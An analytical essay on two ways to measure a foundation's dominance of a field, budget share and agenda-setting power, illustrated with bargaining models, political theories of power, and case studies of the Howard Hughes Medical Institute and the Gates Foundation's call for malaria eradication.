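# Budget share and agenda-setting power: two ways to measure a funder's dominance

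## What the two measures capture and how to test for each

Foundations pay for scientific research, health programmes and advocacy, usually alongside governments, universities and companies. People who call a foundation the dominant funder of a field may mean that it pays for most of the work, or that it decides what the field works on and who gets to do it. The two often go together, but not always. A foundation could cover most of a field's costs and leave every choice to the scientists, or cover a twentieth of the costs and change how other funders spend their money. The difference matters when judging the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust or Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker active in AI safety that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

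### Budget share

Budget share is a funder's spending in a field divided by all spending in that field over the same period. With f for the funder's spending and F for the total:

s = f / F

A funder's own spending is usually easy to find, since many foundations publish their grants. Total spending in the field is harder to calculate because it requires a rule for which spending belongs to the field, called the field boundary.

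In an invented example, a foundation spends $20 million a year on research into a fungus that kills banana plants. Other charities spend $5 million on it, and governments give $15 million in research grants. Universities spend another $60 million on permanent staff and laboratories. Chemical companies spend $300 million developing fungicides, some of which work on this fungus.

| Field boundary | Total spending (F) | Foundation's share (s) |
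|---|---|---|
| Grants only | $40 million | 50% |
| Grants, university staff and laboratories | $100 million | 20% |
| All of these plus company fungicide development | $400 million | 5% |

The foundation does the same thing in every row, but a critic who thinks it runs the field will quote 50%, and its press office can truthfully answer with 5%. All of the boundaries are valid, but they suit different purposes. An estimate of how many grant-funded researchers would be looking for work if the foundation closed should count grants, while an estimate of how soon farmers will have a treatment should include the companies. Two funders' shares aren't comparable if one comes from a narrow boundary and the other from a wide one.

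Money that passes through several organisations causes a smaller problem. Suppose $4 million of the other charities' $5 million came from the foundation. Adding up what each organisation reports would count that $4 million twice. The true total for grants is $36 million, so the foundation's share is 56%.

Even with a well-chosen boundary, budget share counts all dollars equally, including those that can't be redirected. Discretionary money is what a holder can move from one question or recipient to another, unlike money already tied to salaries, programmes or statutory duties. In the banana field, the universities' $60 million goes to people with permanent contracts. Suppose governments have also committed $10 million of their $15 million to programmes that run for several more years. That leaves $30 million in discretionary money this year, of which the foundation holds $20 million. The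 foundation therefore has a fifth of all the money but two thirds of the discretionary money. If a new strain of the fungus appears and work on it needs funding by spring, the discretionary share is the more useful number.

Leaving permanent staff's salaries out of the count can also mislead, because a professor may be free to change topics even though the university can't easily move the salary. The omission will overstate the foundation's weight where permanent staff choose their own questions and need little equipment.

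### Agenda-setting power

Agenda-setting power is a funder's ability to change which questions, people and institutions a field treats as central. Because this influence can work through other people's money and decisions, no budget figure can measure it.

In the banana field, the questions might be whether to breed resistant plants or look for better fungicides. The people are those who train the next generation in their laboratories, sit on review panels and get calls from journalists. The institutions are the research centres, journals, professional bodies and shared rules that the work passes through. A funder can change one of these without changing the others. It might build a new research centre and staff it with established scientists who keep working on the same problems.

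Political scientists have argued about this sort of power since the 1950s. Robert Dahl described power as the ability to get people to do what they would not otherwise do, and he tried to measure it in New Haven. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed other people's options and whose proposals had failed, then counted the successes and defeats. Someone could do the same for a foundation by listing the ideas it backed and counting how many the field took up.

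In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that such a count covers only the disputes that reach a decision. They argued that people also have power when they can keep an issue from coming up. They later called this "nondecision-making", which stops a demand for change before anyone voices it or before it reaches the people who could act on it. For a foundation, the equivalent is an application that nobody writes because everyone knows the foundation dislikes the topic, so it never appears in a grants database.

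Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), thought this was an advance but didn't go far enough. Bachrach and Baratz still looked for a conflict, if only a hidden one, between what the powerful wanted and what others wanted. Lukes argued that people can also exercise power by shaping what others want, so that no conflict arises. A student who enters a field on a foundation's fellowship, and learns it from people the foundation pays, may come to find the foundation's favourite question the most interesting one without anyone overruling them.

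But the student may simply have heard good arguments. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that where everyone seems content, an observer can't determine empirically whether the agreement is genuine. Lukes notes that they suggested leaving the problem to a philosopher. For funders, a researcher can get around it at least partly by finding out what people in the field wanted before the funder arrived.

### What a funder can ask for

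One part of agenda-setting power, the advantage of making an offer to someone with poor alternatives, is easier to define precisely. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyzed it for local budgets in the United States. For example, a school superintendent proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. They can't amend it, and nobody else can put a rival proposal on the ballot. If they vote no, the district gets the fallback, which is whatever the law prescribes and might be last year's budget or nothing. The superintendent wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what the voters want.

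Suppose that one voter's choice decides the matter. This voter's ideal budget is 40, and the voter minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. The fallback is 10, which is 30 below the ideal. So the voter will put up with anything as far as 30 above the ideal, and the superintendent can ask for 70. With m for the voter's ideal and q for the fallback, the highest proposal that passes is:

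p = m + (m − q) = 2m − q

With these numbers, the limit is 2 × 40 − 10 = 70. If the fallback rises to 30, refusing hurts the voter much less, and the limit drops to 2 × 40 − 30 = 50. With a fallback of 40, the superintendent gets 40, which is what the voter wanted. If the fallback is above 40, no increase will pass.

The formula assumes that the voter's losses are symmetric. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) makes an assumption of this kind and sets the fallback at zero, so proposals of up to twice the voter's expected ideal pass. Romer and Rosenthal's own result is less precise but needs weaker assumptions. They write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". As long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve and may increase that budget.

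Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, a school district there that lost its budget vote often had a fallback budget at or near zero. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the change sharply limited the use of the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from voters and school districts, not grantees.

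In the funding version of this example, a foundation takes the superintendent's place and a laboratory takes the voter's. The laboratory would like to spend 40% of its time on the foundation's favourite question, but without new money it can manage only 10%. It will accept a grant that commits it to as much as 70%, which is no worse for it than 10% because both are 30 points from its preferred share. Then a government agency offers a small grant with no conditions, enough for the laboratory to reach 30% by itself. The foundation hasn't cut its spending, but the most it can now demand is 50%.

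So outside money weakens a funder by improving the grantee's fallback, which happens only if the grantee can get the money. If the government had spent the same sum on salaries at other universities, the foundation's budget share would have fallen just as far, but this laboratory would still be at 10%. A falling budget share is therefore weak evidence of falling power until someone checks who the new money reaches.

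The formula counts the voter's ideal twice and the fallback only once. If the foundation can convince the laboratory that the question deserves 45% of its time instead of 40%, the limit rises from 70% to 80%. Worsening the fallback by the same five points would raise it only to 75%. The foundation therefore gains more here by changing what the laboratory wants, the kind of power that interested Lukes, than by making its fallback worse.

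But persuasion has limits when the other side knows who is paying for the evidence. Kim and colleagues studied a proposer who can commission research to win over a voter unsure of the best policy. If both sides already know they want to move in the same direction, the proposer does best by commissioning none. Research helps when the voter might turn out to want the opposite. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the voter's ideal is equally likely to be 40 or −20. The average is 10, so without research the voter will accept a policy of up to 20. A study that settles the question raises that limit to 80 half the time and leaves the policy at 0 the other half, for an average of 40. A funder facing a sceptical field may therefore gain a good deal from honest research that could go against it.

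### Where the model fits funders badly

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer has a monopoly, which few foundations have. If a second foundation wants the laboratory's time, it can ask for 60%, and the first can respond by asking for 50%. This bidding pushes the result towards the 40% that the laboratory wanted. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would bring the result all the way to the laboratory's preference or leave the proposer some advantage. Much also depends on whether foundations compete at all. Several funders who consult the same advisers and back the same projects may leave a grantee no better off than a single funder would.

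Funders can also make repeated offers. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another, each fitted to what the last vote left in place. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many realistic settings, the setter ends up with her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even though the voters see it coming. The result is about legislatures, and a laboratory considering a renewal decides alone, but something similar can happen to it. If it hired five people on the first grant, refusing the second means dismissing them, so the first grant has made its fallback worse.

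A foundation also doesn't know exactly what each grantee would accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) covers a proposer who is unsure which offers the other side would veto and can offer a menu of options. The proposer often does best by offering the full menu, and the party with the veto then frequently gets its first choice. An open call for applications works a little like this. A foundation that runs one may have a huge budget share and still leave much of the agenda to its applicants.

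A foundation may also know more than the people it wants to convince, for example when it brings a technical plan to a health ministry. This advantage can make its proposals harder to get accepted. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately sees which policies are workable and picks one to put forward. In the main example, there are eight workable policies and a one-in-four chance that the other side can judge the proposal on its merits. The proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time, but only 34% of proposals get through, because the other side fears a self-serving choice. The proposer would do around 55% better by letting chance pick the policy. This may be one reason for funders to hand decisions to independent panels, although many will have other reasons.

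Agenda-setting power is hardest to measure when the grantee already agrees with the funder, which is probably also the most common case. A laboratory that always wanted to spend 70% of its time on the funder's question will do so with the grant, and from outside it looks the same as a laboratory that the foundation pushed up from 40%. The foundation enabled the work in both cases, but it overrode the laboratory's own preference only in the second.

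### Four tests

One has to look at the history to find out whether a particular funder changed a field. Four tests help: timing, uptake, withdrawal and resistance.

The timing test is whether the funder moved before the field did. The Rockefeller Foundation made molecular biology a priority from 1933, and Warren Weaver, who ran its natural sciences division, gave the field its name. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly" rooting the new science. The historian Pnina Abir-Am, who has disputed such accounts since 1982, argues that the foundation sped up the move towards molecular explanations in the life sciences but did not directly build the discipline's identity. Both sides can accept that the foundation was early, which made influence possible, but judging how much influence it had requires other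 evidence.

Research on the American civil rights movement includes evidence that funders steer the groups they support and evidence that they follow them. Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), studied the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which campaigned against lynching in the early twentieth century. She argues that funders used their financial leverage to redirect it, which she calls "movement capture". According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's summary, money from the Garland Fund, a foundation, moved the NAACP's focus from lynching to education. The fallback matters here as well. In a post that the University of Washington reported, Francis attributed the fund's influence to how much it could offer an organisation short of cash. But Jenkins and Halcli concluded that foundation support for social movements from 1953 to 1990 was "overwhelmingly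 reactive" to protest, according to the essay *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*. The periods and funders differ, so both findings could be right. Foundations as a group may follow a movement while one of them steers an organisation within it.

The uptake test checks whether others spent their own money on the same thing. It is the test closest to the definition of agenda-setting power, and it requires carefully tracking whose money is spent. If the banana foundation pays a charity to study resistant plants, the charity's spending is still the foundation's money. If the foundation requires universities to match its grants, the matching money shows what they would pay to get a grant but not much about their priorities. A government that starts its own programme on resistant plants, with no grant at stake, is much better evidence. Sometimes others may back a project because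 a respected foundation chose it first. This is a status effect, a change in how work is received that comes from its author's standing rather than the work's quality.

The withdrawal test is to look at what happened when the funder left or refused. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) did this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using all applications for its standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute this small effect to unsuccessful applicants finding money elsewhere. So even a very large funder may have little effect on whether a given scientist's work goes ahead.

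The effects are worse for people with fewer other sources of support. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, a US Census Bureau working paper, follows the staff of laboratories whose NIH money stopped for more than 30 days. Among staff in laboratories with a single standard NIH grant, the interruption raised the probability of not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%. This is consistent with Jacob and Lefgren, who counted applicants' publications, not their employees' jobs. A funder's withdrawal can therefore drive people out of a field without visibly reducing the field's output.

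Testing for resistance means checking whether others could easily ignore or overrule the funder. Brian Barry, whose work Lukes and Haglund discuss in *Power and Luck* (2005), defines power as the ability to overcome resistance and luck as getting what you want without trying. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. Keith Dowding added that some groups are "systematically lucky" because society's structure delivers what they want. To distinguish luck from power, he proposed looking at what happens when someone challenges a group's interests, since only a powerful group can respond.

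Lukes and Haglund think this lets the powerful off too easily, because chance alone can't plausibly explain why outcomes match a group's interests year after year. Business owners constrain politicians just by carrying on their business, without having to threaten anyone. A foundation could likewise constrain applicants who adjust their plans to its tastes before it has said anything to them. On Dowding's account, the foundation may only be lucky. It seems more reasonable to ask when the applicants' preferences formed. The foundation is lucky if they wanted to do this work before it had money to give, but it has power if they came to want it because the money was there, whether or not the foundation meant to use that power.

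When nobody in a field objects to a funder, the reason is therefore hard to tell, since people may agree with the funder, depend on it or see no point in objecting. The useful cases are those where somebody refused and the records show what happened to them as a result. If a ministry turned down a foundation's plan and carried on as before, the foundation had little power over it. A ministry that can't judge a plan may turn down a good one, so the refusal doesn't prove that the plan was bad.

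### Selection that looks like influence

These tests can mislead mainly because funders choose what to fund. A foundation that joins a trend early, or is good at spotting talent, will have funded many successes that would have happened without it.

Suppose the banana foundation picks ten laboratories, and each publishes 13 papers a year once it has the grant, compared with six for the average laboratory in the field. The ten laboratories were already publishing 12 a year when the foundation chose them, and the laboratories it almost chose have stayed at 12. The best estimate of the grant's effect is therefore one paper a year. The other six papers in the gap reflect the foundation's judgement in picking the laboratories. Jacob and Lefgren could make this kind of comparison because they had the unsuccessful applications as well as the successful ones. Most foundations don't publish their applications.

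Trends are harder to deal with because there may be no near miss to compare with. If a new strain of the fungus wipes out plantations across two continents, the foundation and three governments may all start programmes on resistant plants within a year. The foundation will score well on timing if it was the first to commit money, and on uptake because the governments followed with their own money, even though the outbreak caused all four programmes. It helps to look at countries where the foundation had no presence, or at whether the governments had plans of their own before its announcement.

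A foundation can also seem to follow a shift in research that it caused. Researchers who hear that it is about to enter their field may change topics before it makes a single grant, so the dates alone will suggest that they moved first. Good selection can also turn into influence. Once other funders treat a foundation's choices as a guide, a grant that adds only one paper to a laboratory's output may still bring it a government contract, two new professorships and a seat on the panel that decides what the field should study next. Anyone comparing the chosen laboratories with the near misses should count these gains as well as the papers.

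## Howard Hughes Medical Institute: a small share of biomedical money and high prestige

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a US non-profit that employs biomedical scientists and pays for their research mainly from its investments. According to HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), it spent $846.5 million on medical research in the year to August 2025. NIH, the main US government funder of such research, had $47.0 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). If the field is these two funders together, HHMI's budget share is:

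s = 0.8465 / (0.8465 + 47.035) ≈ 1.8%

HHMI's share is similar under other definitions of the field. About 82% of NIH's budget goes to researchers outside its own laboratories, and counting only that money raises HHMI's share to about 2.1%. Adding companies, universities and other charities would push it below 1.8%. HHMI looks big only next to smaller programmes. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) point out in *Incentives and Creativity* that its budget has exceeded what the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, spends on biology.

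HHMI commits most of its money to the heads of laboratories for several years at a time, so it can redirect little of it from one year to the next. But those scientists can redirect it themselves, because HHMI lets them drop one line of research and start another.

### Hiring a person instead of funding a project

HHMI's investigator programme works more like a job than a grant. According to HHMI, investigators become its employees on full salary but keep their laboratories and academic posts at their home universities. A term lasts seven years, and HHMI can renew it any number of times. Investigators who aren't renewed get two more years of support to find other money. Harvard Medical School puts the value of a term at roughly $11 million, or about $1.6 million a year.

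NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for a particular project, typically for three to five years. In 2007 it averaged $225,000 a year before overheads. Reviewers often want preliminary results before they approve a project, and researchers complain that this pushes them towards safe work.

In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. It worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques that resulted. Capecchi later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had strong results in time. An HHMI investigator could have taken the same risk more safely, but the story also suggests that scientists on project grants have more freedom than the terms imply.

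Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied HHMI investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995, when most first terms lasted five years. HHMI ended 15.5% of the appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. Publishing more papers, or more highly cited ones, improved an investigator's chances at the second review but made no difference at the first. Most investigators therefore had about ten years before their results counted heavily.

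### What the name does for a paper

Investigators may add "& HHMI" to their university's name on their papers. Other scientists might cite those papers more because the name impresses them, which would be a status effect. But the papers may also be better, because HHMI picks good scientists or because its money pays for good equipment and staff.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew*, separated status from quality by studying papers that investigators had published before HHMI appointed them. Their sample included 424 of the 443 investigators appointed from 1984 to 2003. They compared these investigators with 2,375 scientists in the same fields who had won early-career prizes such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. For each of the investigators' 7,469 earlier papers, they looked for a "twin", a prizewinner's paper from the same journal and year with a similar number of authors and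 nearly the same citations each year until the appointment. They found twins for 3,636, just under half.

An author's move to HHMI in 1992 can't improve a paper published in 1988, and HHMI didn't fund that paper. If the paper and its twin attract citations at the same rate until 1991 and then diverge, the most likely reason is that other scientists now see the author differently.

Citations to the investigators' papers rose 12% above the expected level, according to MIT News' *How the 'Matthew Effect' helps some scientific papers gain popularity*. In the 2012 working paper, the investigators' papers gained an average of 39.6 citations in the ten years after appointment, 11% more than the 35.7 for the matched papers.

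Most of that gain went to papers from the year just before the appointment. In these 549 pairs, the investigators' papers received 24 extra citations over ten years, while the average twin received 68 in total. The advantage peaked at about three citations in the year after appointment and then slowly shrank. Papers already two or more years old at the appointment showed little or no gain.

Among the recent papers, HHMI's name helped most when readers had the least other information to judge a paper by. It added about 2.6 citations a year to papers in less-cited journals and 1.3 to those in more-cited ones. Authors with relatively few earlier citations gained 2.9 a year, while well-cited authors gained almost nothing. Papers on newer topics also gained more than papers on older ones.

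A cruder comparison would have exaggerated the effect of status. Azoulay and colleagues also compared papers that investigators wrote after their appointment with papers by similar prizewinners. The investigators' papers got about ten more citations, also a gap of about 12%. But more than a third of this gap disappeared when the compared papers came from the same journal, and HHMI's money could explain some of the rest.

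The effect is largest for papers published the year before an appointment, but the matching is weakest for these papers because they had at most a year or so of citations to match on. HHMI's panel may have chosen a paper's author because experts could already tell that the paper was important. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the extra citations came from the kind of eminent scientists who sit on these panels, and few did. That rules out panellists inflating the numbers by citing their own choices, but they could still have been good judges of which papers would do well. The true status effect on these papers may therefore be smaller than 12%. However, the study leaves out how the HHMI name helps an investigator's later work, such as by attracting better students.

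### What the appointment does for a career

*Incentives and Creativity* covers that later work. It compares 73 HHMI investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of the same early-career prizes, who relied largely on NIH for money. HHMI's runners-up would have made a better comparison group, but Azoulay and colleagues didn't have a list of them.

They first estimated each scientist's probability of becoming an investigator, p, from characteristics such as sex, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They then weighted each prizewinner in proportion to:

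p / (1 − p)

A prizewinner with a 50% chance of appointment therefore counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in talent.

By this method, appointment increased the number of papers by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% of life science papers by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The last estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 23% to 215%. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, which is plausible if investigators needed time to set up new lines of research.

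Money surely explains some of this. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. According to NIH, an evaluation done for the agency compared HHMI investigators with holders of the Pioneer Award, an NIH grant for individual scientists, and found similar levels of innovation and impact after adjusting for total support.

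If freedom makes scientists take more risks, they should also fail more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted "flops", papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. Investigators had about 35% more flops, but they also published more papers of every kind. With the same weighting for both measures, they had 31% to 37% more flops and about 25% more papers in total, so the chance that any one paper would flop was only slightly higher. Investigators also published more papers in the bottom quarter for citations, but that difference was not statistically significant.

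In The Cancer Letter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Seeks up to 25 New Researchers* (2014), HHMI vice president Erin O'Shea said that the institute's support makes it easier for people to move into new areas. Azoulay and colleagues tested this idea using the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. They measured the share of keywords on each scientist's papers from 1998 to 2006 that had already appeared on that scientist's papers from 1986 to 1994. The share averaged 8.5% for investigators and 10.4% for prizewinners. The difference is statistically significant, but about nine tenths of the keywords were new in both groups. Investigators also published more papers, which may have added new keywords without any change of direction.

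Investigators' keywords were also newer to science by about 2.7%, or roughly seven months, given that the average keyword was about 23 years old. A wider range of journals cited their work as well. These results suggest that investigators explored somewhat more than they would have otherwise, but they were not working on different problems from everyone else.

### Whether NIH copied the model

HHMI's influence would be much larger if it had persuaded NIH to fund people instead of projects. NIH now has at least two programmes that do something similar. It set up the Pioneer Award in January 2004 to support exceptional scientists doing high-risk research, as Infection Control Today's *First NIH Director's Pioneer Award Recipients Named* reported. In 2015 one of its institutes, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), launched the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA),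 which funds all of a laboratory's research in the institute's field with a single grant.

Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, a commentator's review of the evidence, calls the Pioneer Award "HHMI-style". NIH thought the two programmes were comparable. Wilson, Jonas and colleagues' *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director’s Pioneer* used HHMI investigators as one of its comparison groups and had outside experts rate papers from both programmes. But choosing HHMI as a benchmark several years later doesn't show that NIH had copied it in 2004. There is firmer evidence that NIH copied the Pioneer Award itself. Its New Innovator Award, for early-career scientists, "was modeled after" the Pioneer Award, according to IDA, the research organisation that evaluated both.

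Jon Lorsch, who became director of NIGMS in August 2013, came up with the idea for MIRA. Gobrogge (2015) reports in *NIGMS to pilot new grant program* that Lorsch thought project grants were inefficient and that unstable funding discouraged researchers from proposing creative work. Anyone familiar with NIH's own grants could have reached this view without HHMI's example, although Lorsch almost certainly knew of it.

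Whether HHMI was the source of MIRA matters because MIRA has grown large. By the 2023 fiscal year, it supported 54% of NIGMS-funded researchers with R01-type funding, according to Seger (2024), in *NIGMS Director Highlights Uptake of MIRA Grant Mechanism, New Resources*. NIGMS's annual budget was already above $2.8 billion when ASCB's *MIRA at three years* appeared, more than three times what HHMI spends on research. If HHMI was the source, it changed how a funder with a much larger research budget spends its money. The evidence for that is only circumstantial: HHMI's programme came first, the two programmes are similar, and NIH used HHMI as a benchmark.

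NIH would also find it hard to copy the whole model. Azoulay and colleagues note that NIH has to spread money across many institutions, including less famous ones, and that grants for projects may be easier to defend to Congress than grants for chosen individuals. HHMI's reviews also take up a lot of eminent scientists' time. Almost all researchers support the goals of MIRA, a more modest version of the model, but they disagree about whether it has delivered the promised flexibility and stability, according to Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA*.

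### The four tests

HHMI was early to fund people, appointing investigators at least 20 years before the first Pioneer Awards. There is less evidence that it led the field to new questions. According to The Scientist's *HHMI to Boost, Broaden Spending on Research*, its president said in the 1980s that it would keep 75 to 80% of its spending in a few fields, including genetics and immunology. Both were already well established. By 2014 its competition was open to every biomedical discipline and to neighbouring fields such as evolutionary biology, so applicants had a wide choice of questions.

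The evidence on uptake is weak, even leaving aside the uncertainty about MIRA. If other funders treated HHMI's choices as a guide, HHMI investigators should have found it easier to get NIH grants. Yet when they applied between 2003 and 2008, NIH reviewers gave them an average score of 178, worse than the prizewinners' 162 (lower is better). Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that NIH is hard on exploratory research, but add that investigators may have put less effort into their applications because they already had HHMI's money.

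The best evidence on the effects of withdrawing funding would come from following the investigators whom HHMI dropped. Azoulay and colleagues counted them but left open whether scientists stay more creative once they return to ordinary grants. Most of those dropped could probably find other good funding, since investigators can apply for NIH grants throughout their appointment and the two extra years of support give them time to do so. HHMI therefore couldn't have demanded much control over their topics even if it had wanted to.

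HHMI met some resistance over where its investigators worked. In the 1990s it barred them from major administrative posts and made them resign if they changed universities during their first term. Three of the 76 scientists appointed from 1993 to 1995 left the programme voluntarily, one of them to take a senior university post. The rules affected investigators' careers only while they chose to stay. Scientists outside the programme could ignore HHMI's preferences, though its publishing rules, discussed with the Wellcome Trust's, may have had a wider effect.

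### How much HHMI adds to the people it picks

Before their appointments, the 73 investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers each in the top 1% for citations, already 2.3 times the prizewinners' average of 3.7. Over the rest of the study, the investigators averaged another 12.5 such papers each and the prizewinners another 4.2, a ratio of 3.0. If the investigators would have kept their original lead without HHMI, the appointment increased their output of top papers by about 30%.

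That could be too low because HHMI tended to appoint people after an unusually productive few years, and some of them would probably have slowed down. The weighted estimate of 97% allows for this and implies that HHMI roughly doubled their output of top papers. But this estimate could be too high if the panel recognised scientists who were about to do their best work. HHMI seems to make very good scientists more productive, and much of their lead over their peers seems to come from its skill in choosing them.

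HHMI may have more influence over the next generation of scientists. The 73 investigators trained 83 scientists who went on to win early-career prizes, an average of 1.1 each. The 393 prizewinners trained 90, an average of 0.2 each. Talented students probably seek out HHMI laboratories, so the investigators' training probably doesn't explain all of their students' success. But if HHMI's money and name attract those students, it has still changed who trains the field's future leaders.

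The case that HHMI has changed the questions biomedical scientists ask is much weaker. Its investigators moved to slightly newer topics, and its name drew slightly more attention to recent papers on those topics. Because HHMI lets investigators choose their topics, any larger shift would have to come from the people it selects, and their choices were not very different from those of other prizewinners.

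## Gates Foundation and malaria: how convening changed a field's goal

HHMI funds a small part of biomedical research and lets the scientists it picks choose most of the questions. The Gates Foundation, the largest private foundation in global health, also funds only a small part of the world's work against malaria. But in 2007 it called for eradicating the disease, a goal most malaria specialists had avoided for decades, and within about a year the field's main institutions had adopted that goal. The foundation did this mainly through convening, which means bringing governments, agencies, companies and researchers together around a goal or plan that the convener has helped frame.

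The goal was eradication, which means ending malaria everywhere for good, so that work against it can stop. *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* (Alonso, Brown and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from control, which reduces malaria to a locally acceptable level, and elimination, which ends transmission within a particular area. Both require continued work to keep the disease from coming back.

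### The first campaign and the caution that followed

The World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 with the insecticide DDT and the drug chloroquine. Sri Lanka's cases fell from a million that year to 18 in 1963. The country then cut back its spraying, and by 1969 it had 537,000 cases, according to *Eradicate Malaria?*, a March 2008 New York Times article reposted by WWARN. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and parasites to chloroquine. The campaign had never covered much of sub-Saharan Africa, and WHO abandoned it in 1969.

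The failure damaged the field for decades. Many young scientists had chosen other subjects because they expected malaria to disappear. *The Global Health System* puts foreign governments' direct aid for malaria control at less than $20 million a year from 1975 to 1994. In Pambazuka News' *The great malaria debate* (2010), the health policy expert Richard Feachem recalled that for a couple of decades nobody used the words "eradication" or "elimination" in polite company.

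By 2007, malaria funding was returning, and the World Bank, the US government and the Global Fund, which pools donations to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, had all started large malaria programmes. Elimination was also returning as a goal. WHO had resumed certifying countries as malaria-free in 2004 and held a consultation on elimination in 2006, and southern African health ministers had a regional plan by 2007. Tanner and de Savigny (2008) write in *Malaria eradication back on the table* that such efforts foreshadowed the return of eradication. But these plans covered particular countries and regions, not the whole world.

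### The forum in Seattle

The Gates Foundation brought more than 300 grantees, scientists, advocates and other partners to Seattle on 16–18 October 2007, according to *Malaria Forum* (2007), its final report on the meeting. On the second day, foundation co-chair Melinda Gates called on them to aim for eradication.

In her speech, also published as *Malaria Forum* (2007), she argued that settling for control would mean rich countries accepting malaria in poor ones after eliminating it at home. Control would also cost billions of dollars a year indefinitely, and it might fail because parasites and mosquitoes keep developing resistance. She acknowledged the main objection to aiming for eradication: if the world fell short, funders could give up and malaria could surge back, as it had after the first campaign.

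In his own *Malaria Forum* speech, Bill Gates (2007) then asked the next US president and the head of the World Bank to keep up their malaria funding. He also asked the major donor agencies to agree on a global plan with the affected countries.

Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, endorsed the goal from the stage and dared the audience to join her. She later recalled in a speech (WHO, 2011) that the forum had "created a sensation" and that her endorsement had caused dismay. The heads of the Global Fund and the US malaria programme soon praised the call, and in February 2008 President George W. Bush said the United States would lead the eradication effort. Late that year the Roll Back Malaria Partnership, which coordinates the main agencies and donors, approved a global action plan (Tanner and Hommel, 2010, *Towards malaria elimination*).

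Almost everyone agreed that the tools to eradicate malaria did not yet exist, but they disagreed about how such a distant goal would affect decisions in the meantime. Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria programme, said that nets, medicines and DDT could cut cases by 90% if countries had enough money, but that eliminating the last 10% would be extremely expensive. He worried that governments would hope for miracles instead of paying for dull, costly control work. Tanner and de Savigny were more sympathetic to the goal, but warned that starting with the easiest countries might do little for those countries and take attention from the places with the most malaria. Melinda Gates, by contrast, had argued that people give more generously to end a disease than to contain it.

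### A research agenda and a council

The foundation next paid researchers to work out what eradication would require. PLOS published the resulting Malaria Eradication Research Agenda (malERA) in January 2011, and reports that more than 250 experts from 36 countries took part in 20 meetings over two years. According to Medical Xpress' *malERA* (2011), the leadership council included the heads of WHO, the Wellcome Trust and the US institute for infectious disease research, as well as the foundation's own head of global health, Tadataka Yamada.

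Changing the goal also changed what counted as a useful drug or vaccine:

| Tool | What control needs | What eradication also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A cure for people who are ill | A single treatment that clears every parasite, including those dormant in the liver, protects for at least a month and is safe for healthy people |
| Vaccines | Protection for young children against illness and death | Vaccines for all ages that interrupt transmission |
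| Tests | A diagnosis for a sick patient | A way to measure low levels of transmission, including among people with no symptoms |
| Mosquito control | Treated nets and sprayed walls | Methods that work on mosquitoes that bite or rest outdoors |

After 2007, the foundation emphasised a vaccine that would be much less useful to a programme that only wanted to keep children from dying. People who received it could still catch malaria, but mosquitoes that bit them would not pass it on, according to KFF's *How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, a summary of a Seattle Times report. Alonso and colleagues wanted this research to add to the work on control rather than replace it, but scientists and laboratories have limited capacity.

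Some of the same people led the work for years. The four leaders of malERA's 2016 update included Pedro Alonso, who had led the original project and by then worked in WHO's malaria programme, and Regina Rabinovich, who had run the foundation's infectious disease work, according to MESA's *Refreshing the Malaria Eradication Research Agenda*. A Gates grant still funds MESA, the alliance that carries on the project.

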